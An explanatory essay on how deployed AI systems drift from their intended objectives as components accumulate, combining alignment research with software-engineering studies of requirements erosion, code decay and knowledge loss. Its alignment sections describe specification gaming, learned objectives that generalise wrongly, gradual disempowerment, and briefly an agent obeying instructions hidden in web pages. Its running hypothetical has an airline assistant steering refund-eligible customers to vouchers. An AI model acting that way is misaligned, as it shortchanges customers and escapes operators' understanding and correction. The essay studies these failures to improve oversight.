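# Objective drift in AI systems that accumulate components over years

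## What is an AI system's effective objective, and when is it traceable?

An AI system that stays in use for years rarely stays as its designers built it. Its operators replace the underlying model or train it further, lengthen its instructions, connect it to new tools and let it keep notes on past work. Accretion is growth that leaves the earlier parts in place under the new ones. Each addition usually has a sensible local reason, but together the additions can change what the whole system works toward without anyone having chosen that change. This is objective drift. After enough additions, the operators may no longer know why the system does what it does. Two research traditions are relevant to this problem. Software engineers have worked for decades on connecting a program to the reasons behind it, and AI alignment researchers study why trained systems end up with goals their designers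 didn't intend.

In a hypothetical case, an airline deploys an assistant built on a large language model to settle customers' complaints. Three years later, the assistant steers customers who are entitled to refunds toward travel vouchers. Nobody at the airline asked for that, and no single change to the assistant explains it.

### The parts of a deployed system

What customers think of as "the AI" has several layers. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, separate the model from the agent, which is the model plus its memory, tools and control loop, and from the deployed system, which also takes in other agents, the human operators and the organisation around them. In the airline's assistant, any of the following could push toward vouchers:

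- The model weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that turn input text into output text. They carry general dispositions, such as how far the model goes to please a user. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, changes them. If the airline fine-tunes on conversations that customers rated highly, friendly offers become more likely, including offers worth less than the refund.
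- The system prompt is the standing text that the operator places ahead of every conversation. It can name a goal outright, and omissions matter too: in a trading simulation in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), GPT-5-Mini kept consistently to its assigned goal when the prompt spelled out that the budget included stocks already held, and struggled to do so when the prompt left that out.
- Tools are functions the model can call, such as a database search or a payment form. They decide which outcomes are within reach. If issuing a voucher takes one call and a refund needs a handover to a human, vouchers have a head start.
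- Ranking rules order the documents or candidate answers before the model or the customer sees them. A rule that favours short articles can bury the refund policy while the model stays exactly as it was.
- Memory is what the system stores from earlier sessions and feeds into later ones. A note that customers usually accept vouchers turns one week's observation into a standing premise.

Prompts, tools, ranking rules and memory can all change an AI system's behaviour without changing the model's weights. Richard and colleagues point out that behaviour can therefore shift while the base model's version number stays the same, and *Agent Drift* (2026) describes drift in groups of agents that nobody is retraining. The operator also doesn't control everything that steers an agent. When an agent reads web pages or emails, the model may treat text in them as instructions, and that text arrives only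 while the agent is in use.

### Stated, rewarded and effective objectives

The stated objective is what the designers say the system is for, in a document or specification. A sentence such as "settle complaints fairly" can't train a model by itself, so developers have to turn it into a reward signal, a score used in training to make some outputs more likely than others. The score usually simplifies the stated objective. The effective objective is the goal, or set of trade-offs, that best accounts for what the system actually does. The term doesn't imply that the system has wishes.

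Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, make nearly the same distinctions, using the terms ideal, design and revealed specification. The ideal specification is what the designers want, whether or not they wrote it down, so it can also differ from the stated objective. One of Rudner and Toner's examples is a tool Amazon developed to rate job applicants. Amazon wanted strong candidates, but it trained the tool on the résumés of people it had hired before. This rewarded resemblance to past hires, and the tool gave lower ratings to résumés containing phrases like "women's chess club captain". Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term specification gaming for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome.

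A system's effective objective can also differ from its reward when the reward was fine. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine developers who reward an agent for reaching the door of a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn identical scores in training. In mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects, the agent may navigate competently to the red objects, applying the abilities it learned without pursuing the intended objective. When a system accumulates components, every new tool or data source is a new setting, so an addition can reveal a mismatch that was in the weights from the start. Engineers who search the latest change will then find what triggered the behavior but not what caused it.

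An effective objective is close to what Hubinger and colleagues call a "behavioral objective", the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimise. They warn that arguably anything has one, since a bottle cap perfectly optimises the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Unlike the bottle cap's, a useful effective objective must be much shorter than the list of behaviours it covers and must predict what the system will do in cases nobody has recorded yet. Even then, several objectives may fit, because behaviour alone does not determine a unique one.

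### What counts as drift

Objective drift is a change in the effective objective that nobody decided on and that builds up over successive changes to the system. Other kinds of change can produce the same voucher offers. If the airline's managers decide to save cash and instruct the assistant to offer vouchers first, they have changed its purpose deliberately. If an update breaks the refund form and the assistant falls back on vouchers, it has lost a capability, and the refunds return once someone repairs the form. If a stormy winter brings in more claims of a kind that the airline has always settled with vouchers, the assistant is applying the same trade-offs to a different mix of cases. Engineers call such a shift in inputs data drift, and Richard and colleagues judge that methods for monitoring it are more mature than those for monitoring agents' behaviour. Objective drift also differs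 from goal drift, in which an agent departs from its assigned goal as it works, without retraining. Experimenters have produced goal drift within single long runs.

These distinctions are harder to draw in a running system than in theory. Richard and colleagues describe a military agent that reorders priorities among units. It may have responded correctly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and the output looks the same either way. They conclude that current testing has no criterion for telling acceptable adaptation from drift. The airline has the same problem. Someone reading a log full of voucher offers would need the system's history to tell whether the offers came from a policy, a broken form, or three years of unplanned accumulation.

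### Traceability in both directions

A requirement is a statement of what software must do. *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (Gotel and Finkelstein, 1994) defines traceability as "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement", forwards and backwards, from its origins through specification and development to deployment and later refinement. This is the most widely cited definition in software engineering. The paper also divides tracing into two parts at the point where the requirement is written into a specification. Upstream tracing connects the requirement to its source, such as an interview, the minutes of a meeting or an older system, while downstream tracing connects it to code and other later artefacts. *A systematic literature review of pre-requirements specification traceability* (2024), which covers 77 articles from 1992 to 2022, finds much less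 research on the upstream part. This gap is a problem for studying objective drift because the designers' intention lies upstream.

For an AI system, traceability is the ability to follow a behaviour back to the component and the reason behind it, and a reason forward to the behaviour it produces. A full trace of one voucher offer would contain:

- the conversation itself, with every document the assistant retrieved, every tool it called and every memory entry it read;
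- the configuration at that moment, including the versions of the prompt, tools and ranking rules, and the model's lineage, which is the record of the models, data and training steps it descends from;
- evidence of which part made the difference, for example from rerunning the conversation many times with and without a given memory entry, since one input can yield different outputs;
- the change that brought that part in, with its date and its author;
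- the reason for the change and the source of that reason, whether a complaint, a legal opinion or a cost target;
- the name of someone who can judge whether the reason still holds.

A forward trace starts from the reason. For example, if the reason is a legal duty to refund cancelled flights, the trace would list every prompt line, training example, tool and test that serves that duty. An engineer about to delete one of them would then know what depends on it.

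Traceability comes in degrees. Developers can track prompts and tool use with ordinary record-keeping. Weights are harder to trace because they contain nothing like a line of code that implements a given requirement, and a developer who has documented all the training data may still be unable to show which of it produced a given reply. It seems reasonable to call an effective objective traceable when people can trace the choices that expose the system's trade-offs, such as between a refund and a voucher, and to give little credit for tracing easy cases. A traceable objective can still be a bad one, since an airline could trace every voucher to a documented aim of short-changing its customers.

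### Whether a system of many parts has an objective at all

Tracing a system's effective objective assumes that it has one. A sceptic can reply that a model, a search index and a dozen tools, each tuned by a different team to a different measure, have no single objective, just as a city has no single purpose. The parts need not even share the purpose of the whole. *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, a 2026 paper on systems made of several language-model modules, notes in its account of role drift that a module can drop its assigned role while the system's final answer stays correct.

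Some experiments support the sceptic. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave a model each task repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and split its errors into bias, the part that recurs, and variance, the part that differs between attempts. A model that consistently pursued a wrong goal would show mostly bias. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and safety questionnaires, and found that variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned or acted. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

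These models date from 2025 and are well behind current ones. More importantly, Hägele and colleagues did not think the rewards behind their tasks were badly specified. Where rewards are badly specified, they worry that the recurring part of the error would come to dominate as models improve. Accretion can create this problem by accumulating instructions and rewards that no longer match the intention. Average behaviour can also shift while remaining highly variable. If the assistant offers vouchers erratically, in 20 percent of refund cases one year and 60 percent two years later, its behaviour is inconsistent, but its objective may also have drifted.

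A better reply to the sceptic gives up the single goal. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, describe an assistant's behaviour as a rule for choosing among actions when several objectives compete. They write the action chosen in a context c as

a\*(c) ∈ G( A(c), L, C(c), S(c), U(c), Π )

A(c) is the set of available actions, including refusing and asking for clarification. L holds the estimated scores of each action on the objectives active in that context, such as helpfulness or privacy. C(c) is the set of constraints in force, S(c) the people whose interests count, U(c) the uncertainty, and Π the procedure for settling conflicts. G is the rule for choosing an action based on all of these. The paper proposes the name "objective mechanics" for the study of how systems represent, activate, trade off and revise objectives. It treats the conflict pattern, such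 as personalisation against privacy, as the basic unit of that study.

They also prove that fixed weights on a fixed list of scores cannot always select the right action. Suppose two users each ask for a summary of a document. One user owns the document, while the other user's document contains a third person's private data. If the scores leave out whose data it is, summarising may score the same in both cases, and so may declining. Any weighted sum of those scores then ranks the two actions the same way in both cases, even though the right choice differs. Changing the weights cannot fix this, because the calculation has to include whose data it is.

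Under this framework, people can study drift by testing which of a system's aims takes priority when two conflict, and whether that has changed, instead of asking what the system's objective is. Zhou and colleagues suggest evaluating systems on paired cases that look alike but call for different behaviour. An operator who ran the same pairs after adding each component would have a record of how the system's trade-offs changed.

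The paper acknowledges several gaps in its framework. It gives no complete algorithm, the component that decides which objectives a context activates may fail on unfamiliar tasks, and numerical scores for something like fairness may suggest a precision they lack. It also acknowledges that the question of who has the authority to define the objectives is underdeveloped. G is mainly meant to guide how a system should choose. To describe how an existing system does choose, someone has to infer G from outside, and a rule with so many adjustable terms can fit nearly any behaviour, which is the same problem as in the bottle cap example. The framework also doesn't specify how far G must move before the change counts as a change of objective.

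### Whether the loss matters

Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes how such a loss could end badly on a large scale. Machine learning makes measurable goals easier to reach than the things people care about. For example, reducing reported crimes becomes easier than preventing crime. People build proxies for what they want, and over time the proxies diverge from it. For a while, people notice, improve the proxies and add ad hoc restrictions. Eventually the system grows too complex for people to repair by reasoning, and repair itself becomes trial and error toward some measurable target. Christiano thinks there may be no single point at which people broadly agree that things have gone wrong. The fixes people add along the way are a form of accretion, and each one adds complexity that later fixes must account for.

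*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies a related argument to economies, states and cultures. It argues that these systems have served people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems could not run without human labour and thought. As AI takes over that work, the systems depend less on people and can drift from human interests, even while each individual AI achieves its local goals. The argument also applies to a single deployment, where every component of the airline's assistant could pass its own tests while the assistant as a whole fails the customers. Both works reason about whole societies, from mechanisms and historical analogy. They give a reason to worry about drift but no estimate of how often it happens in one company's software.

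A practical engineer may answer that none of this requires tracing reasons. If the assistant misbehaves, customers complain, someone fixes the fault and adds a test, and the motive behind a three-year-old prompt line matters only as history. Rudner and Toner partly support this view. In simple, circumscribed applications, they expect people to detect specification problems quickly in many cases, and the undetected ones to do limited damage. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar objection about societies. He argues that the feedback loops Kulveit and colleagues describe only ever reinforce the danger, whereas real societies interpret what is happening to them and push back.

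The engineer is right wherever a fault produces a complaint from outside the system. A customer who asks for a refund and gets nothing will probably complain, but one who happily takes a voucher, unaware that a refund was available, will not, and the satisfaction score may even rise. Rudner and Toner worry most about slow, subtle misspecifications that do not show up in tests. Amazon's engineers did catch theirs, but it took them several months, even though they could compare the ratings with a clear outside standard. Richard and colleagues observe that teams tie retesting to declared software releases, so a change that comes from the system's own accumulated memory does not trigger a new test. Ordinary correction works when people can recognise a wrong result without relying on the system's own measures. This requires knowing what the system was supposed to do, and for an old system that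 knowledge is often recorded in requirements documents that may themselves be out of date.

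## How do requirements and documents fall out of step with long-lived software?

A requirements document becomes outdated when programmers change the software without updating the document, or when the world changes and neither the software nor the document does. Both cause requirements erosion, the loss of fit between the recorded requirements and what the system does or should now do. Software engineers have studied this and other forms of software ageing since about 1970. Their evidence concerns ordinary programs that people wrote line by line, but some of their records cover fifteen years or more, far longer than any assistant built on a large language model has been in service.

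### Why software in use keeps changing

Meir Lehman began studying how programs grow in 1969, at IBM. Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution*, follow his ideas through four decades of revision and testing. Lehman first thought that size decided how a program aged. By 1980 he had given that up and sorted programs by their relation to a specification:

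- An S-type (specified) program is correct if it matches a fixed specification. One example is a program that lists every way to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Once it is right, it is finished.
- A P-type (problem-solving) program tackles a problem that has an exact statement but would take too much computing to solve exactly. The rules of chess are complete, yet no computer can search every possible game, so a chess program has to estimate which positions are good. The problem stays the same while the programmers' understanding of it improves.
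- An E-type (evolutionary) program carries out or supports some human activity, such as running a payroll or settling an airline's complaints. The activity changes over time, and the program itself changes it further. Once customers find that the assistant answers at midnight, they bring it questions they would never have queued on the phone to ask.

Lehman's laws apply only to E-type programs. An S-type program is correct if it matches its specification, but an E-type program can match its specification and still fail. If the airline's specification allows thirty days to settle a claim and a regulator later cuts the limit to seven, an assistant that takes twenty meets the specification but misses the regulator's deadline. Lehman put the point more strongly: "No E-type program can ever be relied upon to be correct." The stated objective of such a system therefore has to change too, and somebody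 has to decide on each change and write it down.

Three of the eight laws, in their final wording of 1996, relate to a system's purpose. Under the law of continuing change, users find an E-type system less and less satisfactory unless its developers keep adapting it. Under the law of increasing complexity, each change makes the system more complex and harder to evolve unless someone does extra work to prevent that. Under the law of declining quality, the system's quality will appear to fall unless the developers rigorously adapt it to changes in its surroundings. The code itself may be exactly as good as it was on the day of release. Together, the laws imply that developers can't safely leave a system unchanged. They also suggest why accretion is so common. Adding a part is usually the easiest way to meet the demand for change, and the problems caused by the added complexity come later.

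Some of the laws failed later tests. Lehman drew the first version from a single system, IBM's OS/360 operating system, while most later tests used open-source software. The law of continuing change held up in every open-source study that Herraiz and colleagues tabulate, but the law of increasing complexity failed in most of them. In the Linux kernel, the average complexity of a function fell over the years and an index of maintainability rose, which also counts against the law of declining quality. An earlier thesis on Unix found that only the commercial versions slowed down as the laws predict, while the academic versions grew faster and faster. In a sample of 8,621 projects from the hosting site SourceForge, about 40 percent grew at an accelerating rate, which should not happen if every change makes the next one harder. Most of the others did fit the laws, but two thirds of the sample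 had a single developer, and an abandoned project fits the laws just because it has stopped growing.

These refutations are weaker than they look. Several of the studies measured only size and took accelerating growth as a sign that changes were not getting harder, but a project that recruits more programmers might accelerate even if they were. Average complexity fell in Linux because its developers added many small functions, which can happen while the old, tangled ones stay as they are. The law also exempts systems that someone works to clean up, so a tidy old program does not contradict it. Herraiz and colleagues attributed much of the conflict to the laws' vagueness, since nobody had specified how to measure them. Lehman dismissed an early result on Linux as an anomaly partly because it counted lines of code, whereas he had counted modules.

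The fairly modest finding that remains is that software people use keeps changing and growing. That is enough to make a requirements document hard to keep accurate. The tests provide less evidence about whether a system keeps its purpose, because they tracked size, complexity and defects over time, and none of these compares what a program does with what its designers wanted.

### Fifteen years of a telephone switch

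In *Does Code Decay?* (2001), Eick, Graves and colleagues looked much more closely at the software for one telephone switching system. They had its complete change history, which covered more than fifteen years, about 100 million lines of source code and over 10,000 developers. Their statistics come from one subsystem of about 100 modules and 2,500 files, to which developers had made roughly 130,000 edits.

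They call code decayed if it is "more difficult to change than it should be", judged by the cost of a change, the time it takes and the quality of the result. They admit that "should be" is hard to pin down, since some code is hard to change simply because it does a hard job. So they looked for symptoms of decay. One symptom is the span of a change, the number of files a developer has to touch to make it. In well-divided software, most changes stay in one place. In this subsystem, the chance that a change touched more than one file rose from under 2 percent in 1989 to over 5 percent in 1996.

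Some of that rise could come from growth alone, since a bigger subsystem has more files to touch. Eick and colleagues therefore also examined which modules developers tended to change together. They drew a map that placed two modules close to each other if many changes had touched both. At the end of 1988 the map showed two clear clusters, one of 11 modules and one of 26. Their measure of how distinct the clusters were is

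separation = D / √(s₁ · s₂)

where D is the distance between the centres of the two clusters, and s₁ and s₂ measure how widely the modules in each cluster are scattered. The value was 6.43 in 1988, 3.77 in 1989 and 3.56 in 1996, by which time the clusters were no longer visible on the map. The designers had meant some of these modules to be essentially independent. This is architecture erosion, the growing gap between a system's intended structure and its actual one.

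The decline was less gradual than the word "erosion" suggests, with more than nine tenths of the measured fall coming in a single year. The two symptoms also did not coincide, since the span of changes was at its lowest in 1989, just as the clusters were merging. The data are not enough to tell whether the structure broke down first and the span of changes grew later, or whether the two measures pick up different things.

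Eick and colleagues list several causes of decay. The one most relevant to purpose is a change that violates an assumption of the original design. The switch's designers had assumed that a subscriber's telephone stays in one place. Mobile phones broke that assumption, so the changes to support them were hard to make and could make later changes harder too. Without anyone being careless, the system had acquired a purpose that its structure was not designed for. The list also includes imprecise requirements, inadequate tools, poor communication between developers, and time pressure, which leads programmers to make changes without fully understanding their effect on the surrounding code. One of the risk factors is a heavy load of requirements that has built up over the years, so that "the code is doing things it was not designed to do".

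The remaining results concern faults and effort. To predict how many faults would turn up in a module over the next two years, the best model added up the module's past changes and gave more weight to large and recent ones:

expected faults ∝ Σ e^(−0.75 · age) · log(lines added + lines deleted)

The sum covers all changes to the module, with age in years. A change made a year ago counts a little under half as much as an equally large one made today. The module's change history was the best predictor of faults, and adding its size, complexity or number of developers to the model did not improve it. In a second, weaker model, code a year older than otherwise similar code had about two thirds as many faults.

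That last result is good news for anyone who maintains old code, but it is little evidence that the code still serves a current purpose. These records count faults that somebody noticed and fixed. A rule that has run untouched for ten years may generate no fault reports because it works perfectly, yet still serve a policy that the company dropped eight years ago. In the airline's assistant, the oldest line of the prompt could well be the one that nobody can explain, even though nobody has reported a problem with it.

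Eick and colleagues call the evidence "mixed, but on the whole persuasive". Their model of effort is based on only 54 features and explains 38 percent of the variation. In the model, changes spanning more files appear to take more work, but one coefficient implies that features with more separate edits take less, which they find puzzling. They found no dramatic, widespread decay, and after fifteen years the developers were still adding features to a successful product. Because the study covers one subsystem of one company's software, the direction of the trends is more informative than their size.

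### Requirements that nobody retires

Code gets attention when it breaks, but a requirement that no longer serves a purpose can stay in a database indefinitely. Until recently, hardly anyone had studied how often that happens. In *Obsolete Software Requirements*, Wnuk, Gorschek and Zahda surveyed practitioners in the spring of 2011 and received 219 complete answers from 45 countries. They used the answers to define a requirement as obsolete, whether or not it was ever implemented, if it is not needed for the current or any later release and has little or no value to the product's customers or users. One respondent's description is even closer to requirements erosion: "a requirement that evolved in concept but not in documentation".

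In the headline result, 84.3 percent of respondents consider obsolete requirements a serious problem, but this figure combines the answers "serious" and "somehow serious", and the second is a rather mild complaint. Only 6 percent chose "very serious", and about 10 percent called the matter trivial. The finding about practice is firmer because respondents were reporting what they do, not how they feel. Of the respondents, 73.6 percent said their way of handling requirements takes no account of obsolete ones. In more than half of the answers on detection, respondents said they searched manually, and in fewer than a tenth they mentioned any automation. Another 11 percent of the answers came from people who had never found an obsolete requirement or never thought of looking for one.

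Respondents thought obsolete requirements were more likely to affect projects with more requirements. On a scale from 1 (not likely) to 5 (very likely), they rated the likelihood at 2.17 for projects with about ten requirements and 3.73 for those with more than ten thousand. Short development cycles did not seem to prevent the problem. Most of the 13 people who called it very serious worked with agile, incremental or ad hoc methods, though 13 people are too few to support a firm conclusion. Respondents thought requirements that came from laws and standards were the least likely to go out of date, and ambiguous, inconsistent or misunderstood ones the most likely. This suggests that some of the requirements they called obsolete were already flawed when they were written.

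Over 60 percent of the answers favoured leaving an obsolete requirement in place with the label "obsolete", and about 9 percent favoured deleting it. Keeping it is probably better for tracing, since developers can still use a labelled requirement to learn why an old piece of code exists. But most of these organisations had no process for applying the label.

The survey has real weaknesses. Wnuk and colleagues recruited respondents through their own contacts, social networks and mailing lists, and estimated the response rate at around 8 percent. People who had trouble with obsolete requirements were presumably more willing to answer the fifteen questions. All the answers are opinions or self-descriptions, and the researchers did not count obsolete requirements in actual specifications.

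A larger study supports the same conclusion. *Status Quo in Requirements Engineering* (Wagner, Méndez Fernández and colleagues, 2018) covers 228 organisations in ten countries, with one invited respondent for each. It reports that organisations commonly maintain trace links, which are recorded connections between a requirement and the code or design that serves it, but rarely change the specifications themselves. A developer can therefore follow a link from a piece of code to the right requirement and find that the text is out of date.

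A specification can go unchanged without being neglected. In a companion study of agile teams, Wagner's group found that the teams deal with changing requirements mainly through the backlog, a running list of work to do. They add new requests there and keep the specification as a record of the starting point. This works well for deciding what to build next week, but less well for finding out what the whole system is now supposed to do, because that information is spread across an old document and several years of completed tasks, some of which cancelled others.

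Wagner and colleagues also found that 42 percent of organisations wrote requirements as free-text lists, the most common form. Only about a quarter kept a free-text goal model, which describes the aims that the requirements serve, and 5 or 6 percent kept one in a formal or semi-formal notation. To explain the popularity of brief text, they cite the view that the card describing a feature in an agile project mainly serves as a reminder to discuss it. If so, the team explains the reason for the feature in the discussion, and the surviving card may never have contained it. Where nobody recorded the reason, the upstream half of the trace, from the requirement back to its source, was missing from the start rather than lost over time.

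### Documents that outlive the code

Documentation decay happens when a system changes and its documents, left unchanged, become false. It is easier to count than requirements erosion because a program can do some of the checking. Researchers tried automated checking on the thousand most popular projects on GitHub in mid-2022, and on more than two thousand of Google's projects there.

Their method searches a project's introductory page and wiki for anything that looks like the name of a function, variable or file. It then looks for exact matches in the code, and flags a reference as outdated if the name was in the code when someone last edited the document but is nowhere in it now. In Google's logging library glog, for example, a developer renamed the setting DGFLAGS_NAMESPACE in June 2018, but the documentation kept using the old name.

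Of the 918 popular projects in which the method found something to check, 28.9 percent contained at least one outdated reference. The share was 5.4 percent for Google's projects, most of which are much smaller. The outdated references in the popular projects had been wrong for 4.7 years on average. Only 3.9 percent of all references in the popular projects were outdated, but a large project has many references and is therefore more likely to contain at least one that is wrong.

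The researchers checked the full history of 800 popular projects and found that 82.3 percent had contained an outdated reference at some time. That figure probably includes some false alarms, because maintainers occasionally delete large parts of a project's code and restore them later, and in the meantime the documentation's references to that code look outdated. This also distorts the figures on repair, since restoring the code looks like a fix, and almost half of the apparent fixes came from changes to the code. In another 13 percent of cases, maintainers deleted the whole document, as glog's maintainers did, which removed the outdated reference along with everything else the document explained.

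The method raises false alarms and also misses real errors. The researchers reported suspected errors to 15 Google projects. Four agreed, four replied that the documentation was fine, and seven did not answer. One of the false alarms concerned an installation option that was no longer in the code but that some users still needed to set. The missed errors matter more here. A page can describe a function's behaviour wrongly and still pass the check as long as the function keeps its name. A sentence such as "this tool exists to get customers the money they are owed" contains no name from the code, so the method has nothing to match. Applied to an assistant's system prompt, a check like this would catch an instruction to call a refund tool that no longer exists, but it would miss an instruction to be generous with refunds in a system whose every other part now favours vouchers.

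Code comments might be expected to age better, because a programmer who edits a line can see the comment next to it. Wen, Nagy and colleagues examined this in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Code-Comment Inconsistencies*, using 1,500 Java projects with over 3.3 million commits (sets of changes saved together). They broke the commits down into 1.3 billion small operations, such as altering a condition or renaming a parameter. For each type of code change, they calculated how often the programmer also changed a comment on the same method or class. They counted only cases in which a method had a single type of change, so that they could separate the effects of different types. They also read 500 commits that seemed to repair a mismatch between code and comment, and sorted the repairs by type.

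This design shows which edits prompt programmers to revisit a comment. It can't show how many comments are false, because many edits leave a comment true, and the sample of repairs excludes mismatches that nobody repaired. Wen and colleagues also describe an earlier study of three open-source systems, which found that when a code change led to a comment change, the two were made together 97 percent of the time. Programmers rarely return to update a comment later, so one that isn't updated with the code will probably stay as it is until it misleads someone.

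### Which of these findings concern purpose?

A system that still does exactly what its owners want could clearly score just as badly on the telephone switch's measures. Eick and colleagues say that decayed code can still be correct, and that the changes which cause decay often make the software more valuable. A system in perfect working order could also have an old variable name on an introductory page. Because these measures detect untidiness, they would also miss drift in a tidy system. The airline's assistant could come to favor vouchers while every module stayed separate and every comment stayed accurate.

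Obsolete requirements are more closely tied to purpose, because a requirement is defined as obsolete when no one wants it any more. But the survey groups together obsolete requirements that were implemented and ones that never were. The unimplemented ones waste readers' time, while the implemented ones produce behaviour that runs every day for no one's benefit, and only these contribute to a system's effective objective. The rarely changed specifications in Wagner's survey are evidence that organisations lose the record of a purpose, which can happen long before they lose the purpose itself.

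A direct measurement would compare the designers' original intention with the system's present behaviour and check which differences were deliberate. The telephone company's archive would have been a good place to try this, because each modification came with a short plain-English note on what the developer had changed and why. However, Eick and colleagues were interested in the effort that changes required, and their published measures are counts of files, lines and faults.

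Untidiness may still lead to a loss of purpose indirectly. Suppose that removing the assistant's preference for vouchers means editing the prompt, a ranking rule and a store of old notes together without breaking anything else. A developer with only an afternoon to spare may instead add an instruction to mention refunds more often, which leaves the old preference in place. None of these studies tested whether developers of decayed systems behave like this, though it would fit what Eick and colleagues say about time pressure and shortcuts. Stale documents make the shortcut harder to spot in review because the reviewer has no reliable statement of what the assistant is for, although a team can manage without one for years if enough of its members remember the purpose.

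## What is lost when the people who understood a system leave or stop following it?

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of their program, more than the documents or even the program text. If he was right, a company can keep every file and still lose the most important part of its system when the programmers leave.

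### Naur's theory of a program

Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person who has a theory in this sense can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program knows which part of the world each piece deals with and why it is the way it is. When someone asks for a change, the programmer can see how it resembles what the program already does, and therefore where it belongs.

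Naur's case against documents rests mainly on this ability to see resemblances. People recognise faces and tunes without being able to state their criteria, and he thought programmers recognise similar situations in the same way. Suppose the airline's assistant has one procedure for storms and another for overbooked flights, and then the baggage handlers go on strike. Someone who understands the assistant can tell which case the strike resembles. People can add a rule for strikes to the manual afterwards, but on Naur's view no set of rules will cover every unforeseen case.

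His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on another computer. Group A supplied the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice. In several major cases, group B proposed patches that made no use of facilities already built into the compiler and would have destroyed its simplicity. Group A's members spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but additions of many kinds had made it ineffective.

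Naur calls a program dead once the team that has its theory dissolves. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. New programmers can keep a program alive if they work closely with people who already have the theory. Naur says that rebuilding the theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible". Even a team with some surviving knowledge may end up with a theory that differs from the original. Its members would then maintain the program for a purpose its designers never had, which is one way objective drift can begin.

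The evidence for this is thin. Naur offers two cases, a compiler and a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories, which he either witnessed or heard about from people involved. The monitoring system's long-serving fault-finders worked almost entirely from their own knowledge and the annotated code, while customers' programmers, who had the documentation and full guidance, kept running into difficulties. The compiler's documents discussed at length the facilities that group B overlooked, so group B may simply have read them badly.

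"Strictly impossible" is also stronger than the argument supports. Rules may not fully capture a theory, but a reader can learn from a text that contains more than rules. Naur's own example of a theory is Newtonian mechanics, which includes knowing that the same laws apply to pendulums and planets. Students learn this from books and worked problems, though usually with a teacher's help. The blogger codepoetics objects in *Holding A Theory* that the program itself transmits part of its theory through traces that a reader can follow. The essay adds that large language models follow these traces extremely well, even though they lack a theory of the program and tend to extend the program in odd ways.

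Even if these objections hold, the people who built a system usually know things about it that the code and documents don't convey. Researchers can measure, at least roughly, how much a project suffers when those people leave.

### Counting the people a project depends on

The truck factor of a project is the smallest number of developers that a truck would have to hit before the project is in serious trouble. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimate it from the record of who changed which file. They first score each developer's authorship of each file:

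authorship = 3.293 + 1.098 · FA + 0.164 · DL − 0.321 · ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, DL is the number of changes the developer made to it, and AC is the number of changes everyone else made. Creating a file counts for about as much as seven later changes. The method rescales the scores so that each file's top scorer gets 1, and counts a developer as an author of the file if their rescaled score is above 0.75 and their original score is at least 3.293. It then removes the developer who is an author of the most files, and repeats this until the remaining authors cover less than half of the files. The truck factor is the number of developers removed.

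Avelino and colleagues found that 65 percent of 133 popular GitHub projects had a truck factor of 1 or 2. The result depends heavily on which files count as part of the project. Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, scored 250 with its thousands of contributed installation recipes and 2 without them. The researchers also asked developers of 67 of the projects about the results. Of those who gave a valid answer, 84 percent agreed at least partly with the list of main authors, but only 53 percent agreed at least partly with the truck factor.

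The formula records who made the changes, which can differ from who understands them. It has no term for time, so a developer who wrote a file ten years ago and has forgotten it keeps the same score as long as nobody else edits the file. It would also give a developer full credit for committing an AI agent's code without reading it.

Research on forgetting could correct for some of this, but it relies partly on developers' own estimates. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) describes two studies. Krüger and colleagues asked developers to rate how well they still knew their code, and a later study by Krüger and Hebig also asked developers questions about their systems. Neither method gives a forgetting rate that is safe to apply to the airline's team.

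Rigby, Zhou and colleagues, in *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, measured past losses using the histories of the Chrome browser and a project at the telecommunications company Avaya. For each quarter, they worked out which developers owned which lines, and they counted a file as abandoned once at least 90 percent of its owners had left. At Avaya, the median quarterly loss was 130 files and the mean was 209. Using two risk measures from finance, they found that losses exceeded 642 files in the worst 5 percent of cases and averaged 797 files in those cases. A manager who planned for the average loss would be unprepared for a quarter three or four times as bad, such as one in which several experienced people leave together.

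### Projects that recovered

Projects often survive the loss of their key developers. In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) computed yearly truck factors for 1,932 popular GitHub projects and looked for projects where every key developer had stopped contributing for at least a year. This had happened to 315 projects, or 16 percent. Of those, 128 recovered, meaning that at least one new developer took on enough of the code to count as a key developer. One new developer was enough in 86 percent of the recoveries, and in 64 percent the new developer arrived within a year.

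In 41 percent of the recovered projects, all the new key developers made their first contribution after the old ones had stopped. This is some evidence against Naur's view that newcomers had to work closely with people who already had the theory, though some of the newcomers may have had help. In a survey of what had helped 33 developers take over projects, the most common answer was friendly and active owners or members. The recovered projects were also younger and somewhat smaller than the others when they lost their key developers, with a median age of three years against four, so their theories may have been easier to rebuild.

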